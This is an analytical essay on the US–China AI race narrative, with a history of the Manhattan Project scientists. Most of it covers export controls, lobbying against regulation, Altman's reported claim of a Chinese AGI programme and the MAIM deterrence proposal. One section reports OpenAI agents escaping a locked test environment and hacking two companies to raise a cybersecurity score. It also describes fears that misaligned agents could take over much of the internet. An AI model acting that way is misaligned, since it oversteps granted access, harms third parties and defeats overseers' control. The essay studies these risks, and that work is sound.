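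The dispute over chip exports is a better test of motives than the contracts are, because companies that agree about the race disagree about the policy. Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese model developers, wants tight controls. He called selling advanced chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but also wanted to spread American technology abroad. Each company's view of how to win largely matches its commercial interest. This doesn't mean that any of them is lying, but since they use the race to argue both for and against selling chips to China, something else must explain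 which policy they favour.

Companies are not the only source of the narrative, however. Yujia He and Richard Heeks reviewed writing on the supposed "AI cold war" and found that the framing came largely from state actors and policy commentators who see AI as central to national security. Critics of the framing made several complaints, one of which was that it served commercial interests. The claim that Silicon Valley convinced Washington there was a race therefore leaves out the many people in Washington who did not need persuading.

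Critics have interests and connections too. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic and has also funded CSET and RAND. All four organisations appear in the article, and Liu discloses these ties. Hashim, who co-wrote the paper, edits Transformer, and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the 2026 study. Because these works come from a small group, their agreement should not count as several independent findings.

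Kerry McInerney argued in 2024 that American descriptions of Chinese AI continue older American fears of Japan. The comparison is useful because Japan was an ally and a commercial rival. If Americans described Japan in similar terms, part of the language must come from the United States rather than from anything particular to China's government or armed forces. The similarity is still weak evidence about China itself, since people can describe a real rival in old and prejudiced terms.

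### The race as an argument against regulation

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Senators were questioning him because Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy, had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users.

Opponents used the same argument in 2024 against California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to write to their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Opponents also had other objections, so the veto does not prove that the China argument persuaded him.

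The following year Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. A technology lobbyist quoted by Lawfare said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down" in the race with China, and advertisements for the measure said that China must not get the upper hand. Senator Ted Cruz argued that beating China should come before regulation. The House passed the moratorium in May 2025, but it did not become law. OpenAI used the argument more broadly. Its submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the company even used the race to oppose rules on copyrighted material.

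In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win a race, leaving aside whether there is one. He says it would help only if the resulting lead would last, the rules substantially slow development, and the extra speed would add more to security than losing the safeguards would take away.

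On the first point, he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If a rival can catch up that quickly, a company gains little from the few weeks it saves by skipping a safety test. Aschenbrenner would answer that a few weeks or months could be decisive once AI systems are improving themselves, and a benchmark gap measured before then cannot refute this. The narrowing gap does count against the usual lobbying claim that a testing rule today would give China a lasting lead.

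Abiri's argument that rules impose little burden is weaker. He cites companies that say clear governance helps them develop products, and research that generally finds environmental regulation has small effects on competitiveness. But emissions standards are not much like tests for dangerous capabilities, and the burden of a test depends on how long it takes and what happens if a model fails. He is more convincing on security. Rules that require screening synthetic DNA orders and testing whether models can help with weapons protect a country's own population whoever is ahead, so a government that drops them to outrun China makes its country easier to attack in the meantime.

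If each country drops its safeguards because it expects the other to, both lose the protection and neither gains an advantage. Abiri thinks this policy persists because it suits companies and politicians, but his objections to it would still apply even if every executive who warned about China were sincere.

### Altman and the Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project"

The most specific allegation of a self-interested warning concerns Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It comes from *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which they discussed on a podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, the New Yorker reported that from 2017 Altman repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI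 needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things."

One official looked into the claim and told the reporters, "It was just being used as a sales pitch." Later accounts go further. Futurism writes, in its own paraphrase, that the official concluded Altman "had made it all up". Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, says that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. These three findings differ, because a sales pitch can rest on a real rumour, and finding no evidence doesn't prove that anyone invented the story.

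Altman answered the investigation in a blog post, according to AI Directory, a website that lists AI products. It is unclear whether he or OpenAI has responded to the allegation about 2017. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the investigation also draws on critical memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Amodei, who now runs a competitor. But the judgement that the Chinese project was a sales pitch came from a government official.

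If the account is accurate, Altman inflated the threat, whatever he privately believed. He could truthfully have cited China's published 2017 plan as evidence of ambition, but neither that plan nor his remark "I've heard things" shows that China had a secret crash programme to build AGI.

The episode supports the argument from interest better than the lobbying campaigns do, because it includes the claim, the request for money and the failure to produce a source. It also shows a limit to such claims, since the officials asked where the information came from, and at least one of them checked and was unimpressed. Legislators and members of the public, who see the advertisements and congressional testimony, have no comparable way to check.

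### What defenders of the warnings can say

Someone who benefits from the race framing can still be right, and the charge of self-interest fits some speakers better than others. Representative John Moolenaar, who has no chips or models to sell, told a hearing that the United States must "maintain a decisive lead in the AI race", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. His evidence was that China badly wants American chips. Anyone can check that fact, but a country that mainly wanted AI for its factories and hospitals would want the chips too.

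Countries also arm for their own reasons. Transformer's chronology supports the defenders, because it begins with China's 2017 plan and American alarm comes later. Whoever started the race, China has economic and military uses for AI that don't depend on what Americans say. A critic can accept this and still hold that the framing makes the Chinese effort larger, more secretive or more military than it would have been. Testing that would require knowing what Chinese leaders would have done without the framing.

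Werner herself believes that AI is too powerful for the United States to let a rival take the lead. She grants that companies might reasonably raise the alarm if China were fully committed and the United States were falling behind, but she did not think this was true in 2024, when she estimated that China was about a year behind. On her view, whether to give the warning depends on timing and evidence. Officials who wait until China's commitment is certain may leave too little time to build defences, but warning too early may help to bring that commitment about.

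Some advocates of racing could accept the feedback loop and race anyway. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, they would have to believe that trying to build decisive AI is still America's best bet even if it provokes a counter-reaction from rivals or allies. That position is coherent, but it is much harder to justify than the claim that China is dangerous. They would have to estimate how much faster China would move in response, and whether it might attack rather than compete, before concluding that the lead is worth having.

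## The view that fear can be directed towards safety

Some people who worry about AI accept that fear attracts money and talent, and would rather direct that fear than calm it, but they disagree about how. Some want officials to treat AI safety as part of national security. Others want the United States and China to fear each other's AI projects so much that neither dares to rush for superintelligence. Still others want every government and company to fear fast-improving AI itself, whoever builds it.

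| Proposal | What people have to fear | Who has to fear it | What they should then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety as national security | AI that helps terrorists or hostile states, or that escapes control | Legislators and security agencies | Pay for testing and for guarding models and chips |
| Mutual deterrence | A rival's AI project, and sabotage of one's own | Leaders of the AI powers | Hold back from a bid for dominance |
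| A common danger | AI that improves faster than anyone can control it | Companies, governments and the public everywhere | Develop ways to slow down, and agree to use them |

### Safety work as national security work

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments should view AI "through a national security lens". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt, of the NSCAI, and Wang, of Scale AI, had both already urged America to stay ahead of China in AI.

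They compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology because they think comparisons with electricity or the printing press leave out the danger. On this view, existing government offices could take on some of the safety work. Officials who control exports of enriched uranium could also license and track AI chips. A chip could estimate its location from how long signals took to arrive, and stop working if it had been smuggled abroad. AI companies would guard their models against theft and screen users' requests, much as DNA-synthesis firms screen orders for known pathogens.

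Directing fear towards safety has practical appeal for safety researchers. A legislator who has never heard of loss of control over AI knows what a bioweapon is, and probably has access to a committee with a budget for preventing one.

But the same argument can also justify spending on weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy calls for AI-enabled weapons and domestic drone manufacturing, and it lists both making AI follow instructions and designing military drones as well-defined technical problems. A minister could accept the whole security argument and fund only the drones. What gets funded depends largely on who runs the programme, and Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their government AI institutes in 2025.

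### Making each side fear the other's AI project

Hendrycks and colleagues' more original idea is a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Suppose China learns that an American laboratory is about to let AI systems do all of its AI research. If the Americans lose control of those systems, China is in danger along with everyone else. If they keep control, the United States may soon be able to dictate terms. Either way, Chinese leaders have a reason to sabotage the project, and American leaders have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one. Once both governments understand this, neither has much to gain from starting.

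They take loss of control seriously. They imagine a company making 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. They think people would probably lose control of the AI with present safeguards, and they worry that leaders would take that risk anyway if the alternative seemed to be defeat.

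Sabotage could escalate in steps. A government would start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt the training of its models, then openly launch cyberattacks on its power supply or cooling. It would bomb the data centre or threaten something unrelated to AI only in an extreme case. The authors believe that both countries are already in this position, because nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. They want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also want governments to put data centres far from cities, tell rivals which actions would provoke which response, and allow inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from dangerous projects.

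The plan is partly a reply to others who want a national security approach. Hendrycks and colleagues reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, such as the one Aschenbrenner proposes, because satellites would spot it and China would not wait to see whether it succeeded. They also reject a voluntary pause, because armed forces want the hacking abilities that would trigger it and neither side could check that the other had stopped.

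The fear that is meant to restrain governments could also lead one of them to attack. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about how much AGI would change the balance of power. James Fearon, one of the contributors, argues that it would not allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear state. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, replies in effect that this may not matter, since a leader who wrongly believed a rival was about to gain that ability might still strike. Under MAIM, a project is at risk if any rival believes the project is too dangerous. A sales pitch like Altman's reported claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" could then also become a reason for sabotage.

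MAIM also requires governments to leave some of their most valuable facilities open to attack. Mueller lists hardening and hiding those facilities among the ways to avert an attack, and most governments would want to do both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

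Because training runs are unpredictable, a government may mistake covert sabotage for a software bug and fail to learn that its rival will intervene. It may also mistake a bug for sabotage and retaliate against a country that did nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, count this unpredictability as an advantage because it helps an attacker hide.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still see some value in deterrence, because it slows both sides down while a race speeds both up. They expect it to delay the most advanced AI rather than stop it for good. Hendrycks and colleagues want little more than a delay. They hope that the standoff would push governments to accept inspections, and do not intend it to last for decades.

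### Treating AI itself as the common danger

MAIM depends on having an enemy, but employees of the leading AI companies tried to do without one in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that more than 1,200 of them had signed by 29 July 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and they named no rival country.

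The statement came out a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the incident the first breach he had felt "viscerally". Signatories could cite an actual incident, which few people who had warned about loss of control before them could do.

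A count from the first evening, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* by the blogger thezvi, lists 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its AI company DeepMind, only about 4% of the combined workforce. A larger proportion of senior people signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

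Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, objected that the signatories understated the danger. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that nobody would keep a bridge open while engineers disagreed like that. Thezvi answers that milder wording allowed many more important people to sign, which is probably true. But because of that wording, signing does not commit anyone to a view about when to slow down or by how much.

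In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slowdown straight away. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He proposed that:

- every leading AI company give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do on its own;
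- companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

But Amodei kept warning about China. He wanted to keep restrictions on chips and stop the theft of models so that a slowdown would not let Beijing overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, he wrote again that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His case depends on readers fearing AI enough to accept a slowdown while still fearing China enough to want to stay ahead.

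The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* draws on a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to criticise this combination. The preprint models a race between a leader and a laggard, and in one outcome the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, that outcome disappears when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its chip supply is cut. If so, the plan depends on Chinese leaders becoming more afraid of AI, and export controls do little to bring that about. A chip shortage could still limit how far a sprint got, so the model is a reason to doubt the controls but does not prove them useless.

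The first reactions from governments were not encouraging. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". In China, Global Times called the essay an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Lorenzo Falcucci objects that Amodei called China "militarily existential" while hoping to negotiate with it. He suggests talking about what both countries stand to lose.

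Amodei's best defence may be that the two fears conflict less than they seem to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not copy and learn from them. If American companies held back their new models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and might slow down too. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are rough, and they concern only whether the United States can slow down without falling behind, so they give Chinese leaders no new reason to fear AI.

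Anthropic is itself part of the race. Amodei admits that a leading company can set a better example but also speeds up the whole field. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads its competitors to pursue it too.

### The atomic scientists' campaign, 1945–47

American atomic scientists had already tried to make people fear a technology rather than an enemy. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that as Germany's defeat approached, many on the Manhattan Project worried less about a German bomb and more about a postwar arms race. In March 1945 Leo Szilard wrote a memo warning that an enemy could smuggle atomic bombs into American cities and detonate them later. In June a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, told the secretary of war that a surprise attack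 on Japan would set off an arms race and make international control harder to achieve. Officials kept these warnings secret and did not follow them.

After Hiroshima, scientists from the Manhattan Project took their case to the public. The chemist Harold Urey told readers of Collier's magazine, "I write this to frighten you." Local groups at the project's laboratories joined to form what became the Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied Congress and supplied speakers and articles. In March 1946 the scientists published *One World or None*, a short, cheap book with contributions from Einstein, Oppenheimer, Szilard and others. In it, the physicist Philip Morrison described an atomic bomb exploding over Manhattan. The book sold about 100,000 copies.

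The atomic scientists told Americans that the bomb would not stay secret, that other countries would have it within a few years, and that no defence against it would work. They wanted an international authority to control uranium and atomic plants, with inspectors to enforce its rules. At home they wanted civilians rather than the army to run atomic research.

In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority at the United Nations. The Soviet Union refused inspections and penalties it could not veto while the Americans kept their bombs, and the talks soon deadlocked.

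### Why the fear may have helped the weapons

The historian Paul Boyer, in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), argues that the scientists' campaign helped to prepare Americans for the arms race it was meant to prevent. The scientists were good at frightening people but could offer them little to do about the danger. Readers who had imagined New York in ruins had no way to make Stalin accept inspectors. When the talks failed, people were still afraid, and those who wanted more bombs could argue that if the weapon was this terrible and the Soviet Union would soon have it, the United States obviously had to stay ahead.

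Arthur Compton, the physicist who had directed the Chicago laboratory, drew a similar conclusion in 1946. He wrote that the American monopoly would be "short-lived", and he wanted the United States to use the time to help create a world police force with its own atomic bombs. Byers contrasts him with Franck's group, which had wanted to keep the peace by international agreement.

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, as the scientists had predicted. Most experts had expected it to need four or five years to build one, while General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had expected it to need about twenty. Michael Krepon's *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* describes another strong wave of fear in the United States after the test. Truman responded in January 1950 by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb.

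Boyer's claim about the effect of the campaign is difficult to prove, because nobody can observe an America in which the scientists kept quiet. Other causes were also at work. James Byrnes, Truman's future secretary of state, told Szilard before Hiroshima that having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". Soviet control of Eastern Europe and the Berlin blockade would have alarmed Americans even without the scientists' campaign.

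Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) puts more of the blame on the scientists' disagreements, and attributes the arms race partly to their failure to support the campaign fully. A united campaign might have pushed Truman to offer better terms, but Stalin would still have had to agree to them, and he was already building a bomb.

### What the campaign won

A more favourable reading starts in Congress, where in late 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic research. Scientists lobbied against it, and the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 created a civilian commission instead. The scientists did not get everything they wanted, since the law also imposed strict secrecy and the commission spent much of its money on making weapons.

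The campaign also left behind organisations such as the Federation of American Scientists and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which kept arguing for arms control. From 1957, the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Governments eventually signed treaties, starting with the partial test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because they were too hard to detect from abroad. The campaign's link to these treaties is loose, because the first came 17 years later, after a missile crisis and widespread protests about fallout. But the people who advised on the treaties could build on earlier work.

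The scientists got much of what they wanted when Congress could decide the matter, and very little when Moscow also had to agree. Similarly, under Amodei's plan, Congress could require American companies to admit outside evaluators, but a lasting global slowdown would need China's cooperation. He offers the Cold War Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as a model for limiting how fast AI improves itself. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions. "Pacing the Frontier" does ask for work on that problem, which American researchers can begin before any agreement with China.

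## Does fear of a rival bring scientists in and keep them?

Many of the scientists who campaigned against an arms race after Hiroshima had helped to build the bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. Karp and others who want engineers to work on military AI hold up the Manhattan Project as a model. But scientists can join a project for one reason and stay for another. Eight months before the first American test, Allied intelligence officers learned that Germany had no bomb. That makes the project an unusually good case for seeing who left once the fear had gone, and hardly anyone did.

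### What the first warnings claimed about Germany

In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Birmingham, told the British government that about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would make a bomb able to destroy the centre of a city. They had "no information" that anyone else had thought of the idea. They considered it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the weapon, because the theory was in print, but also quite possible that no German had yet thought of it. To learn more, they suggested watching the Czech uranium mines, looking for German purchases of uranium abroad, and finding out what Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best separation method, was doing.

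They argued for building a bomb whether or not Germany already had one. No shelter would protect people from such a weapon, they said, so the only effective reply was to threaten Germany with another one. Separating the uranium would take several months at best, so a country that waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late. They doubted that Britain should ever use the weapon, since it would kill many civilians, and wanted it mainly as a deterrent.

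The estimate of a pound was much too low. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, which took enormous factories to produce. Frisch and Peierls said that the critical size was their main uncertainty, so they did not inflate the threat. But anyone who underestimates how hard a weapon is to make will also think that a rival could have it soon.

Einstein was equally cautious in the letter he signed for Roosevelt, *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939). He reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments. He did not write that Germany was building a bomb. He thought a chain reaction almost certain in the near future but a powerful bomb "much less certain".

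Leo Szilard, who had gone to Einstein for help, drew a stronger conclusion. According to Not Even Past, he thought the halt in sales could only mean that Germany was developing a bomb. The introduction to Einstein's letter in a later collection of German historical documents goes further and states that the refugees knew of German plans for a nuclear bomb, but the letter shows no such knowledge. Szilard was right that German officials were interested. The German army took over uranium research in September 1939, but nobody outside Germany could say how far the work would go.

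These physicists understood the science, knew the Germans who could do it, and worked out the danger for themselves. They then tried to persuade governments.

### Joining to deter Hitler

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, reasoned the same way on his own. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, recorded in 1998, he says he thought of the bomb in February 1939 and tried to put it out of his mind, because he did not believe a scientist should make such a weapon. But he kept worrying that German scientists might have fewer scruples. When Germany overran Poland that September, he decided that Britain needed the bomb to stop Hitler from using one, and he began experiments in Liverpool. In early 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bombs.

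Rotblat's account is good evidence that fear of a German bomb could bring in someone who otherwise objected to the work. It is harder to say how many others it brought in. By 1943 many of the leading American physicists were already doing war research, such as radar work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They were choosing between two war jobs, and fear of Germany in general was a reason to do either. Most of the more than 100,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to make a bomb, so fear of a German one can't have recruited them. The army also sent conscripts with technical training to Los Alamos.

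Fear of a Nazi bomb did not bring every scientist into the project. Lise Meitner, who with Frisch had given the first physical explanation of nuclear fission, had fled Germany in 1938 because of her Jewish descent. She had as much reason as anyone to fear a Nazi bomb, but she refused to join the British team that went to Los Alamos. Isidor Rabi, one of the leaders of the radar work, turned down a senior post at the laboratory and served only as an adviser. He thought radar would do more to win the war, and he disliked the thought of three centuries of physics leading to such a weapon.

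Those who did join had new reasons to worry. Werner Heisenberg, perhaps the best theoretical physicist in Germany, was working on uranium for the Nazi government. The Germans had also quickly repaired a Norwegian heavy water plant after an Allied commando attack and bombing raid, according to HistoryNet. They needed the heavy water for a reactor. The Allies correctly believed that Germany had a programme, but they misjudged its size.

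### When the German danger ended

German leaders had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. Research continued, but never on an industrial scale. The Federation of American Scientists has published a claim that British atomic scientists learned as early as summer 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, made little effort to tell their American colleagues, and were not believed when they did. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wanted better evidence, so he set up the Alsos mission, in which officers and scientists followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize German laboratories, papers and physicists.

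The mission's first hints came from two Italian physicists, Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick, who said that a German bomb would have taken at least a decade, according to the Nuclear Museum. This was an informed guess, since they had done no atomic work for Germany. In November 1944 the mission reached Strasbourg, where several German nuclear scientists had worked, and its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers they had left. The papers convinced him that the Germans had not built a bomb and probably would not soon, according to the museum.

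Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* introduces him as the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons. He first told the story publicly forty years later. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) warned that leaving out personal matters did not mean they were unimportant.

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract reprinted by the museum, Rotblat recalls a dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 with Groves and James Chadwick, the head of the British team. He remembers Groves saying that the real purpose of the bomb was "to subdue the Soviets", and although he cannot vouch for the exact words, he says the meaning was clear. He was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. If Groves did say this, he already had the Soviet Union in mind as a second rival and did not need Germany to justify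 the project. Naming the Soviet Union as the enemy repelled Rotblat, but it might well have given another scientist a new reason to stay.

It is unclear how much the remark mattered to Rotblat's decision. He stayed for another eight months, as Groves's biographer Stan Norris points out in a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. When the interviewer asked Rotblat in 1998 what had made him think again, he did not mention Groves. He said that soon after he arrived, the size of the American effort had persuaded him that Germany could not have matched it. He still could not rule out a German shortcut, so he carried on until he heard that the Germans had given up. This kind of fear can persist despite considerable evidence against it, because an outsider can rarely prove that a rival has not found an easier way.

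Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, also reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that Chadwick in effect pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists in their team who wanted to visit a Communist colleague in Paris, and Chadwick could simplify matters by removing members who were not British. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen, and he had family in occupied Poland. His stated reason may still be true, but if he left partly because of pressure from Chadwick, the one famous case of a scientist leaving when the threat ended is weaker evidence than it seems.

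### Why the others stayed

Rotblat gives four reasons why his colleagues did not leave with him. The one he heard most often was curiosity. They had spent years on calculations and wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they argued about its use. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that leaving would damage their careers. He writes that these three groups were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

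That is the judgement of one man who disagreed with them, and he could not ask many of them at the time. Security officers forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife. He relied on conversations from before his announcement and long after it. The order also prevented his colleagues from learning that someone had thought the matter through and decided to leave.

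Other evidence supports his account, though. According to CERN Courier, it was common knowledge at Los Alamos that Japan lacked the resources to build an atomic bomb, yet few people there questioned whether to continue. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, testified in 1954 that it had never worked harder to speed up than after Germany surrendered. Richard Feynman, who had joined because of the German danger, said decades later that it had not occurred to him to reconsider when Germany fell. He stayed because he had already made up his mind and was busy with the work, which is a different reason from curiosity or ambition.

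Some people may have stayed because they still believed in the race. Norris writes that by about the start of December 1944 Groves was convinced that there was no longer a race, and that he tried to limit the news from Alsos to keep the scientists working. It is unclear how widely the news spread before Germany surrendered in May 1945. After that, nobody could still believe they were racing Hitler, and the first test was still ten weeks away.

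The project's scientists in Chicago had finished most of their part of the work, so more of them had time to think about what would happen next. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues there signed a petition to President Truman. They wrote that until recently they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, and that Germany's defeat had removed that danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had made the surrender terms public and Japan had refused them. Groves and other officials held the petition back, and Truman probably never saw it.

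The signatories knew that their original reason for building the bomb no longer applied, but they asked for a say in how it was used and did not ask to stop making it. A scientist inside the project could at least hope to influence the government, and one who resigned would probably have lost that chance. Szilard, who had done more than almost anyone to start the American programme out of fear of Germany, also stayed until the end.

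### What Soviet scientists inferred from silence

Early Soviet proposals for a bomb relied more on physics than on fear of a rival. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) used recent, mostly foreign research to argue that a uranium chain reaction was possible. He said the country should organise military work on it, but no large programme followed.

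In April 1942 Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb effort, because he had concluded that foreign physicists were secretly working on a bomb. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. The bookseller Ptak notes that this important result passed without comment in the West. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, looked through foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh. He found no response to his paper, and hardly anything on fission from the physicists who had been publishing on it two years before.

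The Soviet physicist was right that American scientists were withholding their results. Physics Today (1976) recounts that Szilard had pressed his colleagues to do so since 1939 to keep Germany from learning from their work, though many scientists found secrecy alien. American journals gradually adopted the policy, and the secrecy gave the Soviet physicist his main clue. Frisch and Peierls had a similar concern when they asked the British government to keep their memorandum secret, because even a rumour might set a German scientist thinking.

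Flyorov's letter shows how fear could move one physicist, but it can't by itself explain the Soviet programme. Soviet spies had been sending home British reports on the bomb since 1941. Stalin approved a modest project in the autumn of 1942 and made it an urgent national priority only after Hiroshima, when the bomb's existence no longer had to be inferred. By then the state could also assign scientists to the work, which was run by Lavrenty Beria, the head of its secret police.

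Andrei Sakharov, who became the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, is the best-known example of a scientist who stayed in weapons work because he believed in it. In his memoirs he writes that he thought of himself as a soldier in a new scientific war. He believed the world would be safer if the Soviet Union matched American weapons, because neither country would then dare to use them. He admits that the physics also excited him.

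But this belief did not bring Sakharov into weapons work. He had turned down two offers in 1946 and 1947, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, because he preferred pure theory. In 1948 the authorities put him into a hydrogen bomb group without asking him. He says he had no real choice about joining but worked hard by choice. Fear of American superiority may have made him work harder, or it may have helped him accept a job he had not chosen. We cannot tell which from his own account.

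Wanting to balance a rival's weapons also gives a scientist a longer-lasting reason to stay than wanting to build the weapon first. Rotblat's reason ended with the German programme, while Sakharov's would last as long as the Americans kept their weapons, and each new American weapon renewed it. Sakharov began to oppose nuclear tests in the late 1950s because of the harm from fallout, yet he stayed until 1968, when the authorities removed him from secret work after his essay on peaceful coexistence appeared abroad.

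### German scientists who did not fear an Allied bomb

German scientists had used the argument about a rival as early as April 1939, when the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German war ministry that the first country to use nuclear explosives would have an unsurpassable advantage over the others. Harteck later said he had gone to the military because it had the money. The argument seems to have had little effect in Germany after the first grants.

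By 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years. According to the Munich physicist Klaus Gottstein, Heisenberg thought it was beyond Germany's means in wartime and probably beyond its enemies' means too, and the leading authorities accepted this view. This gave them little reason to fear that an enemy would build the bomb before the war ended.

Warnings did reach Germany later. In August 1944, under the heading "Another Utopia", the magazine *Physikalische Blätter* printed a report, cabled via Stockholm, that American scientists were working on a uranium bomb. Heisenberg recalled that at about that time a Foreign Office official had asked him about a rumour that the Americans would drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. He had answered, with complete conviction, that they could not have one.

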